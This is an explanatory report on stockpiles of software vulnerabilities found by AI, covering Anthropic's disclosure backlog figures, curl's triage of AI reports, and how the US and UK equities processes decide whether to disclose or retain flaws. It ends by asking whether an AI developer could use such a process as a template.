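# Holding undisclosed software vulnerabilities found by AI: custody, access, records and the equities-process model

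## What a stockpile of AI-found vulnerabilities is and how it builds up

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as run an intruder's commands or hand over another user's files. In 2026 AI systems began to find such flaws by the thousand. People still have to check each one, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and install a fix. That work has not sped up to match, so vulnerabilities collect at the organisations that run the AI. A holder's stockpile is all the vulnerabilities it knows of that nobody has yet fixed.

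Defenders need the details in a stockpile to write fixes, but an attacker who obtained them could break into the software before the fixes arrive. The holder therefore has to decide who keeps the stockpile, who may read it, what records to keep and when each entry must be removed. Governments faced a similar problem well before AI developers did. Their intelligence agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret to use them, and the United States, among others, runs an equities process, a formal procedure for weighing the competing interests and deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. Whether that procedure suits an AI developer depends a good deal on what the developer's stockpile contains and how it built up.

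A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. But Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. A proof of concept is code or input that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Triage means checking whether a finding is real and how serious it is, and deciding what to handle first.

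A maintainer is the person or group that looks after a piece of software and can fix it. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain the vast majority of it, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and they were struggling with the number of security reports even before AI agents began sending them. Their workload matters to others because nearly all modern software contains open-source parts, and one defect in a popular component can expose many products at once. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

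### From candidate to installed patch

The best-documented store belongs to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the company had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April. Anthropic judged that such models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that other developers would soon have them. It withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that build or run critical software so that they could fix it first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the early partners. Anthropic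 also scanned open-source projects itself. At launch, it said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

Suppose the model flags a serious flaw in curl, an open-source tool and library for transferring data. At this point the flaw is a candidate, which the glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any triage. Only Anthropic has a copy of the record, which can include the exact version and location of the faulty code, a technical description, steps to reproduce the problem and a proof of concept.

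Anthropic then passes the candidate to one of six outside security research firms. According to Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the firm reproduces the problem, judges its severity and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainer. The candidate is now a confirmed finding, and a second organisation has the details.

The report then goes to curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). It arrives privately through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where only the reporter and a security team (seven people at the time) can read it. They agree on a severity and draft a fix. If the flaw is high or critical, they keep the fix private until about 48 hours before the next release, then make it public so that curl's testing systems, which work only on public code, can test it. About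 a week before the release, they also send the details and the fix to a mailing list for makers of open-source operating systems, so that those makers can prepare. On release day, curl publishes everything under a CVE number, the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

More parties hold the finding at every step. In the last week before it becomes public, the AI developer, the review firm, the reporting platform, the maintainers and everyone on the operating-system list have a copy. A custodian who secures only the developer's copy protects the finding for only a small part of the disclosure process.

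A flaw remains dangerous after it is published, because a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Attackers can study the patch or the announcement and work out how to exploit machines that lack the fix. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a case from Google's research in which an AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure. By then secrecy could no longer protect users, and only installing the patch quickly could have helped.

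Many findings skip the outside reviewers. Anthropic sends some unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, and in October 2026 it opened OSS Scanner, a free service that works this way. The maintainers then do the triage (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). Curl enrolled, and on 5 November it received a single email disclosing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a written report and a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team judged five to be real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs with no security consequence, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was mistaken, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it described.

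curl made those 45 reports public almost immediately because it had just changed its rules. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that, from 26 October, reports of low or medium severity go straight onto a public tracker and only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of submissions over the preceding few years had been below high severity. The rule leaves curl with far fewer reports to keep private, but anyone can read about a minor flaw before a fix exists. Eleven of the 45 problems were still open when Stenberg wrote.

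### Backlog and retained vulnerabilities

Everything on the path just described is backlog, meaning the holder has it only because no one has finished checking, reporting or fixing it. A retained vulnerability is one that the holder keeps secret on purpose, usually for spying, policing or attack. An agency that retains a flaw does not tell the maintainer, since a fix would destroy the flaw's value.

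A thief would have little reason to prefer one kind of store over the other, because both contain working knowledge of how to break software that people still use. Entries in the retained kind are probably more valuable on average, because somebody chose each one for its usefulness. The backlog is larger, and its confirmed entries include reproduction steps that a reviewer has already tried.

It is hard to say how much a stolen backlog would be worth. Google's researchers, in the study that Help Net Security summarised, observed attackers exploiting only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. The security firm VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have used (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Both figures suggest that most entries in a backlog would not interest a criminal, but they probably understate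 the risk because they cover published flaws, which defenders could also read about. A thief with a private list of unpatched vulnerabilities could choose the best ones and use them against defenders who did not know the flaws existed.

Policy makers need different remedies for the two kinds. For a retained vulnerability, the question is whether some agency's use of the flaw is worth leaving everyone else exposed. The holder of a backlog has already decided in favour of fixing the flaws but doesn't have enough people. An order to disclose would empty a store of retained vulnerabilities but do little for a backlog, because the reports would only move from the AI developer's queue to the maintainer's.

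The boundary between a backlog and findings kept for use is less clear in practice. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to notify maintainers as soon as possible, but also to pace its reports to what they can absorb, and by May 2026 some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A finding held back for that reason is delayed deliberately, but it still counts as backlog because the delay is meant to lead to a fix. An outsider sees only an unreported finding and cannot easily tell whether the holder is pacing reports for the maintainers' sake, neglecting the finding, or quietly keeping it because it is useful.

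Nobody outside the agencies and brokers that retain AI-found flaws can count them. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam considered whether states and brokers might be using AI to find large numbers of zero-days and keeping them secret. He thought this the less likely explanation for the small rise in zero-day attacks, given how many researchers are looking for the same flaws.

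### Anthropic's backlog in numbers

The backlog is easier to measure because Anthropic publishes counts. The table compares the counts from 2 November 2026 with those from 22 May (Anthropic, 2026) and gives the average daily change over the 164 days between them.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
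| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Anthropic calls the 5,087 reported findings "disclosed". Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, noted on a security mailing list that this means reported to maintainers, not made public (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Most of those findings are still secret, though more people now know about them.

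Subtraction turns the counts into three stocks, one for each place where findings wait.

- **Neither reviewed nor reported:** 37,966 − 6,376 − 3,225 = 28,365 candidates, up from 19,990 in May.
- **Confirmed but not reported by the reviewed route:** 6,009 − 1,862 = 4,147 findings, up from 1,259.
- **Reported but not patched:** 5,087 − 629 = 4,458 findings, up from 1,499.

The first stock is the largest and the least understood. The subtraction assumes that no finding went through both routes; any overlap would make the true number higher. It is also unclear how many of these candidates are real. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they examined, but Anthropic gives them critical and high-severity candidates first, and its rate also counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Curl accepted 11% of its batch as vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's analysis had rated nearly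 all of that batch low severity, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts. Because neither sample is representative, a reasonable estimate of the number of vulnerabilities among the 28,365 candidates ranges from about 3,100, at curl's rate, to about 26,700, at the firms' rate.

The second stock, confirmed findings that have not been reported, shows that reporting is a bottleneck as well as review. Anthropic says human triage limits the rate, but the firms confirmed about 26 findings a day over the period and only nine a day went out through the reviewed route. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported "due to capacity limitations".

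The 4,147 includes duplicates and may include findings that reached maintainers directly, so it is uncertain how many are still waiting to be reported. In May, the same subtraction gave 1,259, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the confirmed high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities still awaiting disclosure at 827, about two thirds of that total. The November evidence points to a shorter queue. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hash commitments, short codes that stand for findings it has reported or plans to report. Only 193 entries were still waiting to go to a maintainer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Either most of the 4,147 will never need a report or the ledger is not up to date with the reviewers' work.

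As for the third stock, more than half of all reports came by the direct route and may contain false positives. The patch count could be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic may miss the patch. It could also be too high, since VulnCheck found only 217 ledger entries marked fixed, about a third of the dashboard's 629.

The two counts behind the daily rates also differ in scope. In May Anthropic counted only what Mythos Preview had found since February. The November figures cover all Claude models and go back to 1 November 2025, so some of the 14,947 additional candidates may be older finds that the May count left out. Growth was also uneven. VulnCheck's previous snapshot, from early September, stood at 26,153, which means about four fifths of the increase came in roughly the last two months. Between October and November Anthropic found that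 many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another and stopped counting the duplicates, so the figure of 21 reports a day is lower than the number maintainers received.

Even with these corrections, AI finds vulnerabilities faster than maintainers patch them. If the figures are taken at face value, candidates arrive more than four times as fast as reports go out and 28 times as fast as patches appear. Even at curl's acceptance rate, 91 candidates a day would contain about ten vulnerabilities, three times the number that get a patch. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have.

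VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure" and argues that findings sit so long that other people discover and fix them first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) supports this concern. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery, meaning that someone else independently finds a flaw a holder already has, and gives this as a reason for shortening the company's disclosure deadlines. Garrity's own evidence is the ledger's 1,654 duplicates, which don't show rediscovery by others because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of its own findings. Bugs that match an already known issue are counted among the 419 "withdrawn" entries, which also include retractions and corrected entries.

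### Many stockpiles

Anthropic's open-source store is the one with a public dashboard, but each Glasswing partner also has its own store, with its own set of people who can read it. By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software, and most partners had found hundreds each in their own code. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. These are in addition to the 23,019 open-source candidates.

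Backlogs build up fastest when one party finds the vulnerabilities and another has to fix them. Partners, unlike Anthropic, can fix what they find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source findings. Anthropic attributes the gap largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to pass through volunteers.

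Findings also pass from one stockpile to another, sometimes deliberately. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that Glasswing partners may now pass findings to organisations outside the programme, and that the Pentagon has been using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government. Others will find the same flaws independently. Stenberg supposes that if curl had not asked for a scan, someone else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same problems. A single vulnerability can therefore be in several stockpiles at once, and its secrecy depends on the least secure of them.

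## How governments decide which vulnerabilities to keep

The United States has had an equities process since 2010, but for years almost nobody outside the government knew how it worked. According to Mozilla, officials put it into operation only after Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that became public in April 2014. Press reports then accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of having known about Heartbleed and used it. The NSA denied this, and Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, repeated the denial on the White House blog and explained how he judged such cases.

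Daniel listed the questions he wanted answered when an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret. Some were about the risk of secrecy: how heavily the internet, critical infrastructure and the economy relied on the vulnerable product, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with the flaw, how likely others were to find it, and whether the government would notice if they used it. Others were about the benefit: how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it had another way to get it, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. He also asked whether anyone could patch the flaw or limit the damage. He did not say how much each answer should count, and wrote that there were no hard and fast rules.

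The post left out which agencies took part, how they settled disagreements and how long they had. Two former White House officials, Schwartz and Knake (2016), urged the government to publish its principles and a high-level map of the process in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*. The Intercept covered their proposal in *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016). The White House released a public charter on 15 November 2017, with a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced for the legal site Lawfare in *Document*.

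### The route through the VEP

The charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) presumes that agencies should disclose the flaws they find unless they can demonstrate an overriding interest in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government learned of it since 16 February 2010, when the first version of the process took effect. A flaw is publicly known if the vendor knows about it or if information about it is in the public domain.

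Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. They are the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Central Intelligence Agency. A cybersecurity official on the White House's National Security Council directs the process. The National Security Agency provides the secretariat, which receives and circulates submissions and keeps the records. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so it is also represented on the board, and it is probably one of the largest sources of submissions.

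The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The agency that has the flaw notifies the secretariat as soon as is practicable. It describes the flaw, identifies the affected products and recommends disclosure or retention.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat alerts the other agencies and asks whether they have an equity, meaning a stake in the outcome.
3. An agency that claims an equity has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation.
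4. If it disagrees, experts from both agencies and the secretariat have seven business days to look for a consensus. If they fail, they send options to the board.
5. The board tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, the members vote on a preliminary determination.
6. An agency with an equity can contest that determination, which sends the dispute up through the National Security Council. If nobody contests it, it becomes final.
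7. After a decision to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible.
8. After a decision to retain, the board looks at the flaw again every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public or someone otherwise mitigates it.

If agencies disagree and use all the time allowed, the options reach the board 13 business days after the submission. Waiting for a monthly meeting could add about 21 more, and notifying the vendor another seven. The vendor would then learn of the flaw about eight weeks after the submission, or later if an agency appealed. The first step has no fixed deadline, so an agency could study a flaw for a long time before the other agencies' deadlines began.

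The board also has options that fall between full disclosure and complete secrecy. It can share advice on reducing the risk without revealing the flaw, restrict how agencies use the flaw, warn American and allied government bodies through classified channels, or inform the vendor indirectly. A count of flaws disclosed and retained therefore leaves out some of what the board does.

### One router flaw under the charter's criteria

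Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in a router that an invented company, Norvane, sells to homes and small offices. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the router's remote-management page over the internet take control of the device without a password. Millions of Americans own the router, as do the regional offices of a foreign ministry that the NSA wants to monitor. The analysts recommend keeping the flaw secret.

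The charter groups its criteria under four headings. The table shows how the router might fare under each.

| Criteria | What the agencies consider | The Norvane router |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product; what access an attacker needs; how likely attackers are to find the flaw; how much harm they could do; whether a patch or other protection would work | Millions of users; an attacker needs only an internet connection; turning off remote management blocks the attack, but few owners would know to do it |
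| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | How useful the flaw is against important targets; whether other means exist; whether disclosure would expose sources or methods | It opens the ministry's network; the NSA has another way in, but a less reliable one |
| Commercial | How relations with industry would suffer if the government's knowledge came out | Norvane and the internet providers that supply its routers would learn that the NSA had left their customers exposed |
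| International | How foreign relations would suffer if that knowledge came out | People and businesses in allied countries use the same router |

The defensive case for disclosure looks strong, but many people never update their home routers, so a patch from Norvane would also help attackers by revealing the flaw. Under the charter, agencies consider whether enough users would install a patch to offset that harm. However, low patching rates also mean that if a criminal found the flaw independently, the damage would last for years. Low patching rates can therefore support either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, and the charter has no formula for deciding which argument is right.

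Despite their broad names, the commercial and international criteria cover only the harm that would follow if the government's knowledge of a vulnerability became known. Losses to Norvane's customers belong under the defence criterion.

Because the router has millions of American users and there is another route to the ministry, the presumption would probably favour telling Norvane. The board might decide the opposite if the ministry used the router widely and hardly anyone in the United States did. *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (Aitel and Tait, 2016) reduces the decision to whether the government will use a flaw and whether the flaw is too dangerous to keep. Dave Aitel, who had worked for the NSA, and Matt Tait, who had worked for its British counterpart GCHQ, argue that the clear cases are easy to decide but that the answers become subjective for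 everything in between. The router example shows why, because the analysts can describe the ministry as a specific target with a specific value, while Homeland Security can only estimate the chance that an unknown attacker will find the same flaw.

### Flaws that never reach the board

The charter makes exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners and for flaws connected to sensitive operations. A classified annex defines these categories. The agency that holds an excepted flaw catalogues it internally and reports it to the board's chair. The other members learn how many such flaws each agency has, but they do not get to weigh whether to keep or disclose them.

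The public text does not define "partner", but the term plausibly covers both foreign intelligence services and companies that sell hacking tools. A foreign service might share a flaw on condition that the United States tell no one, and a seller has a commercial reason to want the same promise. Common Dreams' *We Shouldn't Wait Another Fifteen Years* (2016) reported that the NSA bought vulnerabilities from the French company Vupen, and that the industry opposed clauses giving the United States exclusive rights to what it bought. Without such a clause, a seller can offer the same flaw to other customers. The exception for agreements can therefore exempt from review the flaws that other people are most likely to have already.

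An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning what the flaw is. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) paid an outside party to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. This happened under the older rules, but the same problem would arise under the charter, because a board cannot assess a flaw or disclose it to Apple if no agency can describe it.

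The exception for sensitive operations can remove a flaw from the board's review because an agency is using it, or plans to, against a target so secret that the agency does not want the whole board to know. Such a flaw is likely to have high intelligence value, but it may also be in a product that millions of people use, and the members responsible for defence never get the chance to argue for disclosing it.

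The entry rules exclude more flaws from review. A flaw that the vendor already knows about counts as publicly known, so agencies can exploit it without review while the vendor is still working on a fix. The charter also excludes poor configuration, misuse of a product's normal features, and products designed without security. If Norvane had deliberately shipped its management page without a password, the weakness would be just as useful to an intruder, but it would not count as a flaw for the board to review.

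### Published counts

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the rest before the NSA told them, and the NSA had kept the others for national security reasons. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of flaws behind it. It covers only the flaws that one agency chose to review, and it counts a trivial bug the same as a flaw that opens every Windows computer. It also doesn't show when flaws were disclosed, so an agency could use a flaw for two years, report it once it was no longer useful, and still count it as disclosed.

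The charter called for yearly reporting, but Wilson Thompson (2021), in *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter*, concluded that the process had failed to deliver the greater transparency it promised. Congress had meanwhile required the intelligence director to give the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report each year, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The report must include the number of flaws submitted, the number that agencies discovered but excluded from review, and the number they disclosed. The public gets a short unclassified appendix, the first of which Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending.

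ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were initial submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. The ten are the best public evidence that reviewing older cases sometimes leads to disclosure. But outsiders can't tell how many retained flaws the board reconsidered, so the ten could be most of them or only a small fraction.

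The same gap affects the 29 initial submissions. If agencies disclosed 91% of that year's new cases, there were about 32 cases and agencies kept three. But Aitel and Tait wrote of "hundreds of vulnerabilities a year" needing assessment. If there were 300, the 29 disclosures were about 10% of them. The public figure fits both a small process that discloses nearly everything and a large one that keeps most of what it reviews. The committees receive the number of submissions, so they can tell which it is.

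Even the committees may not know how many of the disclosures led to a patch. The appendix lists that number as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect the information, so some of the 39 flaws may still be unpatched. The appendix also omits the severity of the flaws and how long agencies held the ten older ones. Schwartz and Knake argued in 2016 that the government could publish the number of flaws it disclosed, and how long it had kept them, without compromising sources and methods. The government has now published the number, apparently without harm, which makes it harder to justify still withholding the holding times.

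### Britain's equities process

Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process on 29 November 2018. GCHQ both exploits software and protects it, doing much of the country's defensive work through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the agency. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds. Its starting position is to disclose, and it keeps a vulnerability secret only if doing so has a clear and overriding national security benefit.

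Three bodies make the decisions, according to Tech Monitor's account at the time. An Equities Technical Panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies considers the flaw. The Equity Board sits above the panel and brings in other departments as required, led by a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive chairs an Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the process works and advises on cases the board refers to it. Decisions to retain a flaw are reviewed within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

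British officials weigh what they could do about a flaw, what intelligence it offers and what risk it poses to government, infrastructure, companies and private citizens in Britain and allied countries. Norvane's router would raise much the same issues in Britain as in Washington, although the British criteria give more prominence to whether the flaw can feasibly be fixed. If Norvane had gone out of business, there might be nobody left to write the patch. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said that GCHQ might also keep a flaw secret because disclosure could make the product's users less safe. That reason could apply to a router that can't be patched, even if GCHQ had no wish to spy through it.

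The NCSC promises that anything outsiders report to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed", as Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek reported. Unlike the American exceptions, this one is meant to ensure disclosure, so researchers can report a flaw without worrying that GCHQ will use it for spying.

Some critics wanted the NCSC to be independent of GCHQ. Levy replied that the rest of the intelligence community would still find vulnerabilities, and that a separate NCSC would be much less likely to see them or have a say in their handling (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). This is a reasonable argument for including defenders in the decisions, but it gives less reason to think they will prevail, since they work for the same agency as the people who want to keep the flaw.

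Britain's clearest addition is an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers across British public bodies. *The Equities Process*, published by the commissioner's office (IPCO), explains that the commissioner first oversaw the equities process voluntarily, at the request of GCHQ's director, and that this oversight became a legal duty on 8 December 2022. The UK Government's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022) require the commissioner to keep the process under review, "including by way of audit, inspection and investigation". The VEP charter does not assign anyone outside the participating agencies to inspect decisions in this way.

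IPCO's inspectors have found problems that a count of disclosures would miss. In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, they accepted that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. Keeping fifty flaws could leave the country badly exposed even if the decision to keep each one was defensible. The inspectors also pressed GCHQ to improve ministerial oversight and expected it to send the Foreign Secretary its first annual report on the process.

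By January 2022 the inspectors were satisfied that the process was working effectively and that its decisions were reasoned and properly evidenced and recorded, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*. But they had a new concern about how GCHQ, which runs the process for the whole government, took account of flaws that other public authorities discovered or bought. Exceptions in the American process raise the same problem, because a board can only review the flaws that agencies bring to it.

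The public cannot verify most of this. Neither year's account of the inspections gives the number of flaws GCHQ disclosed or kept. A report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee mentions one decision, but with nearly all the details redacted. The Record quoted a passage in which GCHQ concluded in late 2022, under its equities process, that it had "no option" but to take some action over an unacceptable cybersecurity risk. The published text identifies neither the flaw nor the action.

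Inspection also depends on funding. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among eight responsibilities that the commissioner has taken on since 2017 without extra funding. The office's 2025/26 budget was about 4% lower than the previous year's, and the office warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or shallower inspections.

### The argument over the VEP

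Schwartz and Knake thought the American process worked well enough that it should be made more permanent. In 2016 it was only an administration policy, which the next president could abandon without asking Congress. They wanted the president to formalise it in an executive order, with regular review of retained flaws, a yearly public report and stronger outside oversight. They also proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and barring agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements with the people who sold them vulnerabilities.

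An executive order would have been more visible than an internal policy, but a later president could still revoke it. In 2017 a group of senators went further with the PATCH Act, a bill to establish the review board in statute, but Congress did not pass it. The charter that followed met some of Schwartz and Knake's demands, including published criteria and yearly review, but left the secretariat with the NSA and kept an exception for partner agreements. The charter is still an executive policy, but the yearly report to Congress has a basis in law, so a president who dropped the process would at least have to explain to Congress why the report was empty.

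The proposal on sellers drew the strongest objections. In *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, Hennessey (2016) welcomed parts of the paper but called some of its proposals counterproductive. Aitel and Tait warned that restrictions on purchases would raise prices or send sellers to governments with fewer conditions. That is plausible, but it also supports the reformers' main worry, because if sellers can easily take a flaw elsewhere, the United States cannot assume that it alone has it.

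Aitel and Tait objected to the equities process as a whole. They said it takes about two years to turn a discovered flaw into a fully integrated tool, so a process that might order disclosure at any point makes it risky to invest in one. Disclosure can also expose past operations. If Russia records the traffic on its networks, its analysts can use a fix published by Microsoft to learn what an attack on that flaw looks like, then search the old recordings to find which computers the Americans broke into. For this reason they especially disliked using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it, an option Daniel had included among his questions in 2014.

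They also doubted that disclosure protects many people. They saw no clear evidence that American agencies and their Russian or Chinese rivals held the same flaws, and they said most breaches did not involve zero-days. They argued that reporting one bug at a time would do little to stop attackers finding another. For example, they noted that GCHQ's defensive arm had reported two flaws in Firefox without causing Mozilla to change how it built the browser. They allowed that the argument for disclosure might be stronger if the NSA handed over hundreds of bugs at once.

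The point about exposing past operations is the hardest to answer, because disclosing any flaw that has been used carries that risk. The charter deals with it only by having agencies consider sources and methods. The claim about overlap was weaker even in 2016, since the lack of evidence could equally mean that nobody had been able to compare secret arsenals. Common Dreams noted that independent discoveries of the same flaw were already well documented. AI has since weakened the claim further, with Anthropic reporting more rediscovery in 2026. AI has also made bulk disclosure possible. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox are much closer to the hundreds that Aitel and Tait had in mind than to GCHQ's two.

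Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that their analysis missed the purpose of the process, which is to consider more than intelligence needs. If the process never set back the NSA's work, the government would not be weighing the agency's interests against anyone else's. This answers the complaint that the VEP harms intelligence work if the security gained is worth the loss. The published figures cannot show whether it is, because the government does not record whether its disclosures lead to patches.

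Aitel and Tait made another criticism that holds whether or not one sides with the intelligence agencies. They said that properly assessing the technical and operational details of hundreds of flaws a year would need an expert staff of thousands. The estimate looks high, and they did not show how they reached it, but the board does judge flaws individually and its members have other jobs. Daniel himself now wants changes. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge in vulnerabilities found by AI makes changes necessary.

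## Whether an AI developer can use the equities process as a template

Suppose an AI developer, rather than the NSA, had found the flaw in Norvane's routers. The developer does not spy on foreign governments, so the main argument for secrecy does not apply. It still has to decide when to tell Norvane, whether to tell a government first, and how much to publish if no patch appears. Anthropic and OpenAI make such decisions under policies they wrote themselves, and neither policy sets up anything like the VEP's review board.

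### Comparing the two, feature by feature

A developer with a backlog does not face the VEP's central question of whether to use a flaw or get it fixed. It faces the rarer cases in which disclosure could itself hurt users, such as when nobody will patch a vulnerable router. The charter's defence criteria already cover those cases, and a developer could adopt them almost unchanged, but it would not need the criteria on intelligence value.

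The VEP also brings together government agencies with different missions, and even a single agency can be divided. Healey and Daniel recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. A developer's disagreements are mostly with people who do not work for it. Maintainers may want fewer reports, while the users of their software want faster fixes. On a committee of employees, nobody's job would be to argue for either group, and every member would answer to the same chief executive. A developer would therefore have to bring in outsiders, whereas every seat on the VEP's board belongs to a government body.

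An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw acts under a legal power to spy, and the equities process charter obliges it to consider disclosure. An AI developer has neither that power nor that duty, only its own promises. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) reserves the company's right to depart from the policy and states that nobody may rely on it. Anthropic describes its deadlines as aims. A maintainer who felt badly treated could complain in public but would struggle to enforce either policy.

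A developer has a harder time keeping flaws secret because it mostly depends on employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements, whereas a government can prosecute an official who leaks a classified flaw. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal any new code-breaking algorithm the AI companies discover. But a developer has no spying operations to protect, so it can publish totals, dates and outcomes that the government keeps classified. Anthropic's dashboard already gives outsiders more information than the intelligence director's appendix, which reports a single number.

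No outsider has the kind of access to a developer's files that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has to GCHQ's. The closest equivalent is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who came together in late November 2026 to assess some of Anthropic's results. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praised the group and called for more institutions like it. The group's members can probably judge a mathematical claim better than any general inspector could. However, they assessed drafts that Anthropic chose to show them, while an inspector is useful mainly because they can ask for files that nobody has offered.

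Neither a government board nor a developer can make a vendor fix a flaw. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, in the Times Leader, cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting last year. A government can at least set conditions on the software it buys, while a developer's main way to put pressure on a vendor is to threaten to publish. For vulnerabilities it reports from January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if they are critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90. If a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

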